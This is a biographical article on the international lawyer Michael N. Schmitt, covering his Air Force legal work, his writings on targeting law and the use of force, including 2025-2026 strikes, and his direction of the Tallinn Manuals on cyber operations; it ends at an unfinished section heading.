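# Michael N. Schmitt: from US Air Force judge advocate to scholar of the law of war

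## Advising commanders and teaching officers: Schmitt's career and posts

Michael N. Schmitt is an American international lawyer who served in the US Air Force for twenty years and has since taught the law of war at military colleges and universities in Germany, Britain and the United States. He is now Professor of International Law at the University of Reading in England. He is best known for the Tallinn Manuals, two restatements of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by groups of experts under his direction. In 2013 he was one of the first lawyers to argue in print against a ban on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Long before either project, he advised Air Force commanders on what they could lawfully attack.

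### The rules a military lawyer applies

Two bodies of law matter here. The law on the use of force governs when a state may resort to force. A government that sends tanks over a border to seize a province breaks this law, even if its gunners take care to spare civilians. The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight. It binds both sides equally, so a soldier defending an invaded country who shoots a prisoner commits a war crime.

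In a talk to American and European specialists (*Ethics and Military Force*), Schmitt (2002) broke the legality of an attack into three questions: whether the target is legitimate, whether attacking it is lawful given the foreseeable harm to civilians, and what care the attacker must take.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so a pilot may bomb an armoured column but not the market beside the road. An object becomes a military objective when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Schmitt gave the example of a field, which troops may burn to clear a line of fire but not to deny food to the population. The US Navy's legal handbook extends the definition to objects that sustain a war effort, which brings in parts of the economy, but many other states read the rule more narrowly.

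Proportionality, the second test, bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. For example, an air force may not flatten an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked army truck. Schmitt called the comparison "extraordinarily difficult", because there is no common unit for measuring civilian suffering and disrupted enemy communications. He was firmer that the harm includes indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on the grid, and harm to civilians whom the enemy forces to act as human shields. He thought it reasonable to argue that harm to voluntary shields does not count.

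Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For example, a commander who can attack an arms depot at night, when the next street is empty, should not attack it at noon. The attacker must also call off a strike once it becomes clear that the target is not legitimate or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

These rules concern how a force uses its weapons. A few weapons are unlawful per se, meaning illegal whatever the target. Schmitt's example was a biological weapon whose spread nobody can control. He excluded cluster bombs and landmines from that class because an army can use cluster bombs against troops in a desert and lay landmines in a marked field.

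Most of this text comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. The US government still regards most of the treaty's provisions on distinction as restating customary law, which binds every state. An American military lawyer therefore applies much the same rules as a German or British one, but as customary law rather than treaty law.

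### Intelligence officer and judge advocate

Schmitt earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in political science at what is now Texas State University. He graduated in law from the University of Texas in 1984, according to the University of Reading (2020), and later earned a master's degree in law from Yale. His CV on the University of Texas page *Michael N. Schmitt* lists his whole Air Force service, from 1979 to 1999, as work as a judge advocate, a lawyer serving as an officer. That cannot be quite right for the years before he had a law degree. *Michael Schmitt*, the profile from New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security, lists him as an intelligence officer and judge advocate, which fits the dates better.

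The Air Force he joined was still catching up on the law of war. In 1972 Senator Edward Kennedy had asked why it, unlike the Army and the Navy, had no manual on the subject. The Air Force published its first manual in 1976 and then set out to train all its members. Bridge (1994) recalled in *Operations Law: An Overview* that many of the early sessions met with "apathy--or worse", because aircrews disliked lawyers telling them how to do their jobs. By 1994 lawyers called the wider practice that had since developed "operational law". It covers everything a commander's legal adviser needs in planning and running an operation, from the rules on targets to basing agreements and the call-up of reservists.

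The 1991 Gulf War did the most to bring lawyers into military planning. *A Planning Primer* (Heintzelman and Bloom, 1994) quotes the air commander, Lieutenant General Chuck Horner, as saying that it was the first air campaign in which a military lawyer had reviewed every target. Charles Dunlap, another Air Force lawyer of that generation, described the same change in *How Can the Law Serve as the Basis for "Humanitarian Intervention"?* He had started out teaching the law of armed conflict and ended up advising commanders directly.

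Schmitt's postings in these years are known mainly from his awards. He was named outstanding judge advocate of the US air forces in southern Europe in 1985 and in all of Europe in 1991. He also taught future officers at the Air Force Academy in Colorado, probably around 1990, when he published a technical report there. In 1994 he was a major and the staff judge advocate, or senior lawyer, at Iraklion Air Station in Crete.

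From Crete, Schmitt contributed to the same journal issue as Bridge. The editors had conceived the issue as a handbook, but Schmitt (1994), in *The Resort to Force in International Law*, warned colleagues that they would be disappointed if they hoped for a catalogue of rules. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or under the Security Council's authority. Schmitt argued that this ban had become an aspiration because it depended on a system of collective security that the Cold War had crippled from the start, and that what states did was often a better guide than the text. On this view, policy-makers needed a lawyer to forecast whether other states would judge an option lawful and to give an opinion on whether it would serve a minimum of public order.

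That is recognisably an adviser's idea of law. Its obvious weakness is that, if practice outweighs text, a powerful state can supply the evidence that the rule has lapsed by breaking it often enough. Schmitt acknowledged that the International Court of Justice had taken the opposite view in 1986, when it treated the ban as one of the few rules from which no state may depart.

### Over northern Iraq: what the legal adviser does

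Schmitt's operational experience came largely from the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. After the 1991 war, the United States and its allies mounted Operation Provide Comfort to protect and supply the Kurds there, and barred Iraqi aircraft from the area. The Clinton administration later continued the no-fly zone as Operation Northern Watch, a change in name only, according to *War on the Rocks*. The Reiss Center says Schmitt was legal adviser to the air component of Provide Comfort, which ran the flying, and then to the combined joint task force of Northern Watch, the headquarters over all the services and countries taking part. His biographers do not date either tour. In 1998 he published *Clipped Wings: Effective and Legal No-Fly Zone Rules of Engagement*, a long article on the legal side of such missions.

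Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, against what and on whose authority forces may fire. They may be stricter than the law, for reasons of policy or diplomacy, but never looser. Mistakes in applying them can kill friendly troops. On 14 April 1994, for example, two American F-15 fighters enforcing the zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein discussed the shootdown alongside the Secretary of the Air Force's assurance the year before that such missions needed no special training and that briefings before take-off were enough.

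The fullest account of the lawyer's part in Northern Watch comes from Deptula (2023), who commanded the task force in 1998 and 1999. *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective* describes how he and his judge advocate rewrote the rules during that command. Deptula did not name the lawyer, so the account illustrates the post Schmitt held but may not be about Schmitt himself.

On 28 December 1998, an Iraqi battery fired three missiles at a flight of F-16s. The pilots evaded them, but the mission commander in the air had to radio headquarters for permission to shoot back, because under the standing rules only the task force commander, Deptula, could authorise the use of weapons. Deptula gave permission at once, and within seven minutes the battery's radar and launchers were destroyed. Afterwards he asked why his crews needed permission for something the law already allowed them to do in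 self-defence.

An adviser's first task is to answer that kind of question by separating legal limits, which a commander cannot change, from policy limits, which he can. The requirement to call home was policy. Deptula and his lawyer went through the 25-page document and moved the decision to fire to the mission commander in the air, while the task force commander kept the power to stop an engagement. Deptula also wanted a new line allowing his aircraft, after any hostile act, to hit any part of the Iraqi air defence system and not only the site that had fired. This change was legally delicate because striking a launcher that has just fired is easy to justify as self-defence, but striking a radar many miles away is harder. The argument for striking the radar rests on it and the launcher working as parts of a single system.

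The Turkish General Staff then had to approve the text, because the aircraft flew from Turkey. Deptula, his own lawyer and a second one from US European Command went to Ankara and read it line by line with a Turkish general and his legal adviser. Deptula had worked out beforehand which wordings mattered. He gave way on nearly every one the Turks questioned, and they accepted the crucial line. The lawyer from European Command whispered that Deptula was getting through a two-week process in two hours. By the spring of 1999, Deptula said, the Iraqis had no working surface-to-air missiles left in the north. His counterpart in the southern zone still had to ask higher headquarters, and sometimes the Secretary of Defense, for permission.

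A planned strike leaves more time for advice than a missile launch does, and the adviser's work follows Schmitt's three questions. If the target is a radar on the edge of a village, the lawyer asks the intelligence staff what the object is, who uses it and how recently anyone confirmed that. The lawyer then weighs the planners' estimates of the blast area and who will be inside it against what the strike should achieve. If another weapon, direction or hour would achieve the same result with less harm, the lawyer says so. Last, the lawyer checks whether the rules of engagement let this commander approve the strike or require approval from a higher level.

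Lawyers reject targets less often than an outsider might expect. Deptula, who planned attacks for the 1991 air campaign, remembered one case, in which a lawyer at another headquarters ruled out a statue of Saddam Hussein and a pair of giant crossed swords in Baghdad on the ground that they were historical monuments.

The commander makes the final decision. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American campaign in Afghanistan, Deptula's staff watched by drone as the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, entered a mud building near Kandahar. Two fighter jets with 1,000-pound bombs were waiting 20 miles away. The legal adviser at US Central Command told General Tommy Franks that the expected damage area included a neighbouring hut, and Franks never approved the strike. Deptula thinks the lawyer did her job and the general made the wrong decision. He had wanted the strike and was telling the story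 two decades later, but he has a point about the law. The test is whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the advantage of killing the enemy's leadership, which a damage estimate alone cannot determine. A hut inside the damage area therefore does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

In 2008 Schmitt and Michael Kramer, an Army judge advocate, replied to an article which claimed that military lawyers hamper operations and weaken civilian control of the forces. They argued in *Lawyers on Horseback?* that judge advocates support civilian control by making sure that commanders understand and follow what civilian leaders want. They added that people who see lawyers as an obstacle reveal their own lack of operational experience. That last argument would not work on Deptula, who has plenty of operational experience and complains at length about restrictions on bombing. But he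 blames the White House and senior commanders for those restrictions, and calls judge advocates indispensable.

### Teaching officers and officials

Schmitt began teaching before he left the Air Force. In 1996, as a lieutenant colonel, he graduated first in his class from the Naval War College in Rhode Island, which gives senior officers and officials a year's course in strategy and national security policy. He stayed for two years as an instructor in international law.

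Schmitt retired from the Air Force in 1999 and took up an international law chair at the George C. Marshall European Center for Security Studies. The centre, in the German town of Garmisch-Partenkirchen, is a German-American institute that teaches security policy to officers and civil servants from many countries. He was founding director of its main residential course, the Program in Advanced Security Studies, and served as dean from 2008 to 2010.

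He also did outside work in these years, not always for governments. In his University of Texas CV he lists consulting from 2004 to 2007 for David Hicks, an Australian held at Guantánamo Bay, in his defence before the US military commissions. He also lists advising the Turkel Commission, Israel's inquiry into its interception of a flotilla bound for Gaza in May 2010. During the Libyan uprising of 2011 he was a legal consultant to the World Food Programme.

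Schmitt held the chair of public international law at Durham University for a year, and the university also awarded him a higher doctorate, the D.Litt. He then returned to the Naval War College, where he took over the international law department on 1 October 2011, according to *Mike Schmitt named as the new Chairman of the International Law Department*, a notice on the website of the *Journal of National Security Law and Policy*. He ran the department and the Stockton Center for research in international law until 2019, when the college made him professor emeritus.

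From 2013 to 2020 he was also a professor at the University of Exeter, and in 2016 he became a distinguished scholar at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. West Point's Lieber Institute studies the law of armed conflict, publishes the online journal *Articles of War* and hosts a project to produce a manual on artificial intelligence in warfare. Policy Forum's *Michael Schmitt*, a biography from that period, lists him as holding posts at Exeter, the Naval War College and West Point at the same time.

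He joined Reading in April 2020 and began with an executive course in international cyber law for 38 officials from 16 countries and the Organization of American States. The Dutch foreign ministry paid for the course, which moved online because of the pandemic. The president of Estonia had awarded him the Order of the Cross of Terra Mariana in 2017 for promoting cyber defence, and NATO's Allied Command Operations gave him its Serge Lazareff Prize in 2023.

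Accounts of Schmitt's present posts conflict. Some online biographies still list him as a distinguished scholar at both West Point and the Naval War College, and *Michael Schmitt*, from the University of Texas' Strauss Center, still lists the West Point title. His current institutions' pages are the better guide. The University of Reading's *Michael Schmitt* and the Reiss Center both describe the two posts as former ones, and the Lieber Institute's *Prof Michael N. Schmitt* lists him as a guest author, above a notice that authorship does not indicate affiliation. None of the three gives a date or reason for the change. He now holds a chair at Reading, is a non-resident distinguished scholar at the Reiss Center, which works on law and national security, and is a member of the board of editors of the online journal *Just Security*.

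## Judging military operations: his writings on the law of armed conflict

A legal adviser judges an attack before it happens, using whatever intelligence the staff can supply. Since leaving the Air Force, Schmitt has mostly judged attacks as an outsider, using public facts, and he has often disagreed with the human rights organisations and UN bodies that do the same work.

### Necessity as part of the rules

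His method rests on an argument he made in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* (2010). The law of armed conflict reflects two principles: military necessity, which gives weight to what armed forces need to fight effectively, and humanity, which gives weight to limiting suffering and destruction. Schmitt argued that each rule is a compromise between them that states have already agreed to. The clearest example is proportionality, which weighs one against the other. Necessity is therefore not a separate rule that can excuse a breach or forbid an attack that the other rules allow.

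A commander therefore cannot plead necessity for breaking a rule. German generals tried this defense after the Second World War to justify killing civilians in reprisal, but an American tribunal rejected it. Schmitt gave a harder example, in which a special forces team behind enemy lines captures a soldier. The team cannot finish its mission with a prisoner, and if it releases him he will raise the alarm. Although they could lawfully have shot him a minute before his capture, they may not harm him now, so they must either abandon the mission and take him back or tie him up in a way that lets him eventually get free. Schmitt conceded that this may seem irrational but allowed no exception. Necessity excuses an act only where states wrote an exception into the rule, as they did for the ban on destroying enemy property, which does not apply when the needs of war imperatively demand the destruction.

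The same reasoning applies to critics, who have to show that an attack broke a particular rule as states wrote it. Schmitt applied this to the Goldstone report, a UN inquiry into Israel's operation in Gaza in 2008 and 2009. The inquiry found that Israeli strikes which killed 99 policemen were disproportionate, although it accepted that some of the dead may have belonged to armed groups. Schmitt answered that nobody can call civilian harm excessive without knowing how many fighters were there and what part they played in the conflict, because the harm has to be weighed against the military advantage of attacking them.

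The method does not always favour the attacker. The inquiry had suggested that a force may attack without warning if the value of surprise outweighs the harm to civilians. Schmitt replied that the duty to warn does not depend on that comparison, so the inquiry was asking for less than the law requires.

In 1997 Schmitt treated necessity as a limit on military operations, as the Air Force's 1976 manual had. In 2010 he noted that he had changed his mind.

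He worried more about who makes the law. Only states can make it, by treaty or by practice, and they have to live with the results in war. Courts, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) do not bear the military consequences of demanding more restraint, and Schmitt thought they often presented the law they wanted as the law that exists. He criticized the lawyers of the George W. Bush administration more harshly. They had argued in 2002 that a new kind of war had made parts of the Geneva Convention on prisoners obsolete. He called such reasoning "more nefarious" because it came from a state.

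The argument works best for rules with definite content, such as the ban on killing prisoners. It helps less with words like "excessive" and "feasible", because states agreed on the words but left much of their application open to interpretation. In the essay Schmitt usually interpreted them using American and British military manuals and the views of states that fight often, and much of his disagreement with humanitarian organisations is about that choice of sources.

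### Satellite phones in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion, US aircraft carried out fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. All fifty failed, and they caused dozens of civilian casualties. In some strikes, planners located the target by intercepting his satellite phone. Human Rights Watch, in its report *Off Target*, argued that this practice had "turned a precision weapon into a potentially indiscriminate one". According to the report, the method located a phone only to within about 100 metres, so a bomb that landed exactly on its coordinates could still hit the wrong house.

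Schmitt published his own legal assessment of the Iraq campaign in the 2003 volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. In the same volume, three Human Rights Watch staff, Dinah PoKempner, Marc Garlasco and Bonnie Docherty, defended their report in *Off Target on the Iraq Campaign*. Schmitt thought the report was legally much sounder than Amnesty International's earlier one on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but he explained in a 2010 essay why he still disagreed with it.

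Schmitt wrote that a method of attack is indiscriminate only if the attacker cannot direct it at a specific military objective. The law requires no particular degree of accuracy. The phone fixes put the bombs in the general vicinity of the target, and informants on the ground often backed them up. He thought the real difficulty was that the leaders kept moving, which raised the question of whether the planners had taken all feasible precautions. He thought they probably had, since they had to act quickly or lose the target. He also faulted Human Rights Watch for leaving out proportionality. The advantage of destroying the regime's leadership would have been enormous, and it does not matter that the strikes failed, because the test is what the attacker expected.

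The two sides differed mainly over which rule applied to the imprecise phone fixes. Human Rights Watch held that not knowing where in a neighbourhood the man was could make the attack itself unlawful, while Schmitt treated it as one of several circumstances in judging the attacker's care. He is right that hindsight does not count, but his answer has two gaps. The rule he quoted requires a *specific* objective, and the general vicinity of a man in a residential street is not obviously specific. Also, a planner who knew that the first thirty strikes had failed could not expect as much from the thirty-first. Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagreed again in 2013, over autonomous weapons.

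### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A villager who fires a rocket at a convoy is clearly a lawful target while he does it. The treaty does not settle whether he is still a lawful target at home the next morning, or whether the man who built the rocket was ever one.

The ICRC spent five years studying direct participation in hostilities with a group of experts that included Schmitt. The experts could not agree, so in 2009 the ICRC issued its *Interpretive Guidance* on the subject as its own view alone. Nils Melzer, then one of its legal advisers, wrote the document.

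Schmitt found much of the Guidance useful but thought that it protected too many people who fight. Under its test, someone assembling a roadside bomb in a workshop does not take a direct part in hostilities, because the assembly does not itself cause the harm. Schmitt could not imagine states accepting that result, since such bombs were causing most of the casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Nearly all the experts who had military experience or who served governments at war agreed with him.

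He also objected to what critics call the revolving door. Under this rule, a farmer who plants a bomb every night is a lawful target from the time he sets out until he returns, but is protected in between, while a soldier on the other side may be attacked even in his sleep. Schmitt would have treated the farmer as a target until he clearly gave up fighting. Melzer's Guidance defends the revolving door as deliberate, because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. The rule does not apply to members of an armed group who have a continuous combat role, and they are targets at all times, provided the group belongs to a party to the conflict.

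The Guidance's most contentious passage holds that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances, and that killing an adversary where there is plainly no need would defy basic notions of humanity. Schmitt saw this as the error his essay was about, because it adds necessity as a separate rule when the existing rules already account for it. The law protects helpless enemies by forbidding attacks on anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. He argued that surrendering is the fighter's responsibility and that the attacker does not have to offer him the chance.

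Melzer answered Schmitt and three other critics in the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* in 2010. He defended the Guidance's position that the other side does not always have a right to kill someone who has lost protection from attack. The Guidance does not require soldiers to run extra risks to take a prisoner, and Melzer expected the limit to matter mainly where an army firmly controls the ground. In one of the Guidance's examples, the army could simply arrest an unarmed civilian who is phoning targeting information to the enemy from a restaurant.

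So both men would allow the shot in a firefight. The treaty's text supports Schmitt on the restaurant case, since no article requires capture. His reading is weaker on the revolving door, because the words "for such time as" limit the loss of protection to a period of participation. A test that keeps the farmer targetable for weeks between attacks stretches those words, which is awkward for a writer who insists on keeping strictly to what states agreed.

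### Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders. Three days later Schmitt published *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) with the Lieber Institute. The article concerns the law on the use of force. Under that law, a state may defend itself against an armed attack before it happens, but only if the attack is imminent. On the traditional view, an attack is imminent when the enemy is just about to launch it.

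Schmitt has argued since 2003 for a looser test, the last window of opportunity. The enemy must have committed itself irrevocably to attacking and must have the capability to do so, and the defender must be about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. He then took Israel's case through each condition:

- **Intent.** Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades. Some scholars regard this as talk for a domestic audience. Schmitt thought that those who make such threats should bear the risk of others believing them, above all when the threat is nuclear.
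- **Capability.** Iran had no nuclear weapon, and the US director of national intelligence had said in March that it was not building one. But the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the attack and could not rule out a diversion of material to weapons. Schmitt thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran was likely to acquire soon and could then hide underground.
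- **Last chance.** Israel might not have been able to reach a finished weapon. On the other hand, the United States and Iran were due to hold another round of talks on 15 June.

Schmitt concluded that lawyers could make a respectable case for or against the legality of the attack, and that the talks were the weakest point in Israel's case. Under the traditional test, the attack was unlawful.

Of his recent judgments, this one best supports the charge that he leans towards the military. In 2003 he had required an attack that was "almost certainly going to occur". In 2025 he judged Israel's case no more than arguable, and acknowledged that even this meant reading all three conditions generously. A state could make much the same case against any hostile neighbour with an advanced nuclear programme.

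But he rejected an easier way to justify the attack. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein had argued that once a war is under way, a state may fight on until the enemy is crushed, without having to meet the conditions of self-defence again. Schmitt agreed that Israel and Iran had been at war for some time, but held that a major change in the fighting after a lull, such as an attack on nuclear sites, needs its own justification.

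### Drug boats and the raid on Venezuela

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats on the high seas that it suspected of carrying drugs. By early December it had killed 83 people in 21 strikes. The Trump administration claimed that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman rejected that claim in *Expert Q&A on U.S. Military Actions in Venezuela and Boat Strikes* (*Just Security*, 2025).

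An armed conflict between a state and a group requires a group organised to fight and violence that is both intense and prolonged. The cartels are organised to sell drugs, and trafficking is not combat. Without an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict, which permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters on sight, does not apply. Peacetime law applies instead, and it allows police to kill only to stop a grave and immediate threat to life. Schmitt and his co-authors concluded that every strike was an extrajudicial killing under human rights law and murder under American law. They also rejected self-defence as a justification, because bringing drugs into a country is not an armed attack on it. They pointed out that the Coast Guard had intercepted a record 500,000 pounds of cocaine in the previous fiscal year without killing anyone.

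They then assumed for argument's sake that there was an armed conflict, and found the strikes unlawful even so. Even Schmitt's broad view of what counts as direct participation in hostilities does not cover crews carrying drugs. On 2 September US forces had struck one boat a second time and killed two survivors. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. It also states that an attacker generally need not count shipwrecked military personnel when weighing proportionality, and the three authors disagreed with that. Schmitt told the Associated Press, in *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*, that killing people clinging to a boat was "clearly unlawful".

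In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that reportedly killed about 80 people. Schmitt and his co-authors called the raid an unlawful use of force that had started an international armed conflict. They argued that the law of armed conflict now applied, but that it gave the United States no new right to attack traffickers, who were civilians. Killing them as part of that conflict would, in their view, be a war crime as well.

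Schmitt disagreed with his co-authors about whether a state that strikes an armed group on another state's territory, without the other state's consent, is also in a conflict with that state. Most specialists hold that it is. Schmitt, like the US government, thinks this is not necessarily so when the striking state is defending itself against the group. He would not extend the exception to drug gangs.

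### The Iran war and law as "friction"

On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman (2026) published another *Expert Q&A*. According to the Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026), they concluded that any American strike in the circumstances would be illegal, whether the reason was Iran's repression of protesters or its damaged nuclear programme. This fits the test Schmitt had applied in June. Iran was further from a weapon because its nuclear sites had already been bombed, so it was harder to claim that the last chance to stop it was about to pass.

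The US government defended the campaign in April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which the Jewish Virtual Library reposted. It described the campaign as the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict, and also claimed to be defending itself and Israel. In June 2025, Schmitt had rejected the idea that an existing conflict could replace a new case for self-defence. Other military lawyers disagreed. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), published on the Duke University blog run by the former Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap, disputed the view of many legal scholars that the strikes were unlawful.

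Schmitt allows armed forces a good deal of room in how they fight, but he has been much stricter with the United States about whether it may use force at all. Israel's attack in June 2025 is the exception to this pattern. These judgments do not show a simple bias towards the armed forces.

As the war went on, he wrote more about strategy, a subject he had expressly left to others in his article on the Israeli attack. In August he argued that airpower alone is unlikely to win a war but can do much to prepare the way for other means, according to Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026).

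On 1 December Schmitt and Eric Jensen (2026) argued in *Law as "Friction"* that anyone who treats compliance with the law merely as a constraint on a campaign will systematically misjudge its effects. "Friction" was the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that makes simple things difficult in war. Schmitt had touched on the benefits of compliance in 2010, when he wrote that undisciplined troops are hard to lead, stiffen the enemy's will to fight and turn the local population against them. How far those benefits outweigh the drawbacks will vary from war to war, and Deptula, the former Northern Watch commander, would give the drawbacks more weight.

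## Drafting a manual: the Tallinn project on cyber operations

In 1999, the year he left the Air Force, Schmitt took up cyber attacks. States had written almost no rules for them, whereas he could judge air strikes and attacks on boats by rules that states had written with such weapons in mind. In *Computer Network Attack and the Use of Force in International Law*, Schmitt (1999) asked when one state's cyber operation against another breaks the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force.

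### The 1999 test

Lawyers had usually sorted coercion by its instrument. Bombs and troops counted as force, while embargoes and propaganda did not, however much harm they did. Schmitt thought this a workable shorthand, because armed force usually does the worst harm. The shorthand fails for cyber operations, since much the same technique can shut down an academic network for an afternoon or cut the power to a hospital without back-up generators.

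Schmitt thought it largely uncontroversial that an operation meant to directly cause death, injury or physical damage was armed force. For other operations, he proposed using six factors to compare the foreseeable consequences with those of armed force. The table applies these factors to an expanded version of a scenario from his article. In this version, hackers working for one state corrupt the account records of another state's largest bank, forcing it to close for a week.

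| Factor | What is typical of armed force | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | It injures people or destroys property | Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, but customers cannot get at their savings |
| Immediacy | Harm comes at once and leaves little time to settle the dispute | Harm starts when the bank opens the next morning |
| Directness | The act causes the harm without much help from other causes | The closure follows directly, but a wider panic would depend on how depositors react |
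| Invasiveness | The act crosses into the target state | The hackers alter data on computers inside the target state |
| Measurability | Observers can easily establish the damage | Auditors can count the lost records but not the lost confidence |
| Presumptive legitimacy | Violence is unlawful unless an exception applies | Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime in many countries |

Most of the factors suggest a use of force, but severity, the first on Schmitt's list, does not clearly do so, and he did not say how much weight to give each factor. His own two examples were easier to classify. Hackers who disable air traffic control in a storm, causing an airliner to crash, have used force. Disrupting military research on a university network is not a use of force, because nobody suffers measurably and any effect on a future battlefield is remote.

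In doubtful cases, Schmitt recommended presuming that the operation is a use of force. He reasoned that it would probably be illegal anyway, as interference in another state's affairs. The presumption would not let the government of the bank's country bomb the hackers' headquarters, because a state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", a narrower category.

Some of his contemporaries preferred to look at severity alone. Schmitt answered that this would be a new standard, and that states were more likely to accept an extension of the one they had. His argument was as much a prediction about governments as a legal one, and governments still differ over cases like the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) gives three American examples, all involving physical destruction: a nuclear meltdown, a flood from an opened dam and aircraft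 crashing after interference with air traffic control. France and the Netherlands accept that an operation without physical effects can qualify as a use of force, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, and several of the criteria they use also appear in the second Tallinn Manual.

Later writers often credit Schmitt with seven factors. Foltz, who assessed the "Schmitt Analysis" in a US military journal, counted responsibility as the seventh. In the 1999 text, responsibility appears only in an endnote, as "arguably" a seventh factor. Schmitt added there that it concerns whether anyone can attribute the act to a state, a practical problem that does not affect whether the act is lawful.

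The first Tallinn Manual kept the six factors, with small changes to their names, and added two more, the military character of the operation and the involvement of a state. The experts also changed the list's purpose by presenting the eight factors as considerations likely to influence governments when they judge an operation, not as legal criteria. This made the test a forecast of other states' reactions. Schmitt had told Air Force lawyers in 1994 that policy-makers needed such forecasts from them.

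### How the experts wrote the first manual

In April and May 2007, hackers attacked Estonian networks on a massive scale. The attacks followed riots over the government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, as Schmitt recounted in *Cyber Operations in International Law*. Government lawyers could not readily say whether this was a use of force by Russia, or an armed attack that would entitle Estonia's NATO allies to come to its defence.

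The following year NATO accredited the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn. States including Estonia, Germany and the United States sponsor the centre, which receives no NATO funding and is not part of NATO's command structure. In 2009 the centre invited independent specialists to write an expert manual, a non-binding restatement of existing law set out as rules with commentary. Other groups had already written such manuals on war at sea and on air and missile warfare.

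Schmitt wrote in the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) that a few people met in Tallinn in September 2009, decided the project was worthwhile and sketched a table of contents. They then brought in a larger group of practising lawyers, academics and technical experts. It had twenty members, including senior officers who gave legal advice on cyber operations, according to *The Tallinn Manual and International Cyber Security Law* (2013). One member was Nils Melzer, who was then defending the Red Cross guidance on civilians who fight, which Schmitt and others had criticised. Two more of Melzer's critics, William Boothby and Kenneth Watkin, also joined.

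Each expert researched some topics and proposed rules on them. Three teams refined the combined draft and took it to the full group, which held eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012 and sometimes sent text back to the team that had worked on it. An editorial committee then met twelve times to check the commentary. Outside specialists reviewed the draft, the committee revised it, and the experts met again in July 2012 to approve the text. Cambridge University Press published the manual, which has 95 rules, in 2013.

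US Cyber Command, the International Committee of the Red Cross and one of NATO's two strategic commands sent observers. They took a full part in the discussion and drafting but could not block a rule, which needed the consent of all the experts. Some experts wanted stricter or looser rules than those the group adopted. The group drafted a rule broadly where states had done and said too little to show precisely what the law was.

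The experts recorded their disagreements in the commentary, where they tried to set out every reasonable position, including those of observers, states and outsiders, without naming who held it. For example, they all agreed that a force may not launch cyber attacks against civilians, but they disagreed on which operations count as "attacks", a term that the law of armed conflict reserves for acts of violence. A commander who wants to wipe the enemy's pension records will therefore find several views in the commentary on whether the rule applies.

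Requiring unanimity is a less demanding test than it sounds, because a group can always meet it by making the rule vaguer. An adviser who reads only the rules will therefore think the law more settled than the experts did. The commentary also shows which arguments other governments' lawyers are likely to make.

### Peacetime operations and the consultation of states

Most hostile cyber operations fall far short of war. The first manual barely dealt with espionage, theft or sabotage below the level of force, although government lawyers faced such cases every day. The centre therefore commissioned a second edition in 2013, and Schmitt directed it while holding posts at the Naval War College and the University of Exeter.

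*Tallinn Manual 2.0* came out in 2017. Schmitt said in a launch statement published by the Atlantic Council that it has 154 rules. The CCDCOE credits it to nineteen experts, who added an analysis of operations below the level of force or armed conflict. Its subjects include sovereignty, jurisdiction, the standards for attributing an operation to a state, human rights, diplomatic law, and the law of the sea, air and space. The experts left out trade law and intellectual property.

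This time specialists in each subject wrote the first drafts, and the experts revised them in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016. Schmitt explained in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that the book is the work of two groups. The second group wrote the peacetime rules and replaced the first nine rules of the old manual. The first group approved the changes to the remaining rules, and neither group vetted the other's work.

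States had avoided involvement in the first manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to The Hague to comment on the drafts in three two-day sessions. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations attended, speaking unofficially and on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to them. Some governments also sent written comments, and in many cases the experts refined the text in response. Schmitt led one discussion in April 2015 with legal advisers from 35 countries, according to the University of Exeter's *Mike Schmitt Update on Progress of the Tallinn 2.0 Project*.

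The Dutch had a reason to make this effort. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the risk that private projects would outpace governments and nudge the law in directions governments did not want. A legal adviser who disliked a draft rule had a strong incentive to attend and object.

Neither edition binds any state or represents the views of NATO, the Tallinn centre or the governments that commented. States must follow a rule that correctly restates customary law, but only because the custom already binds them.

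### Were the experts too Western?

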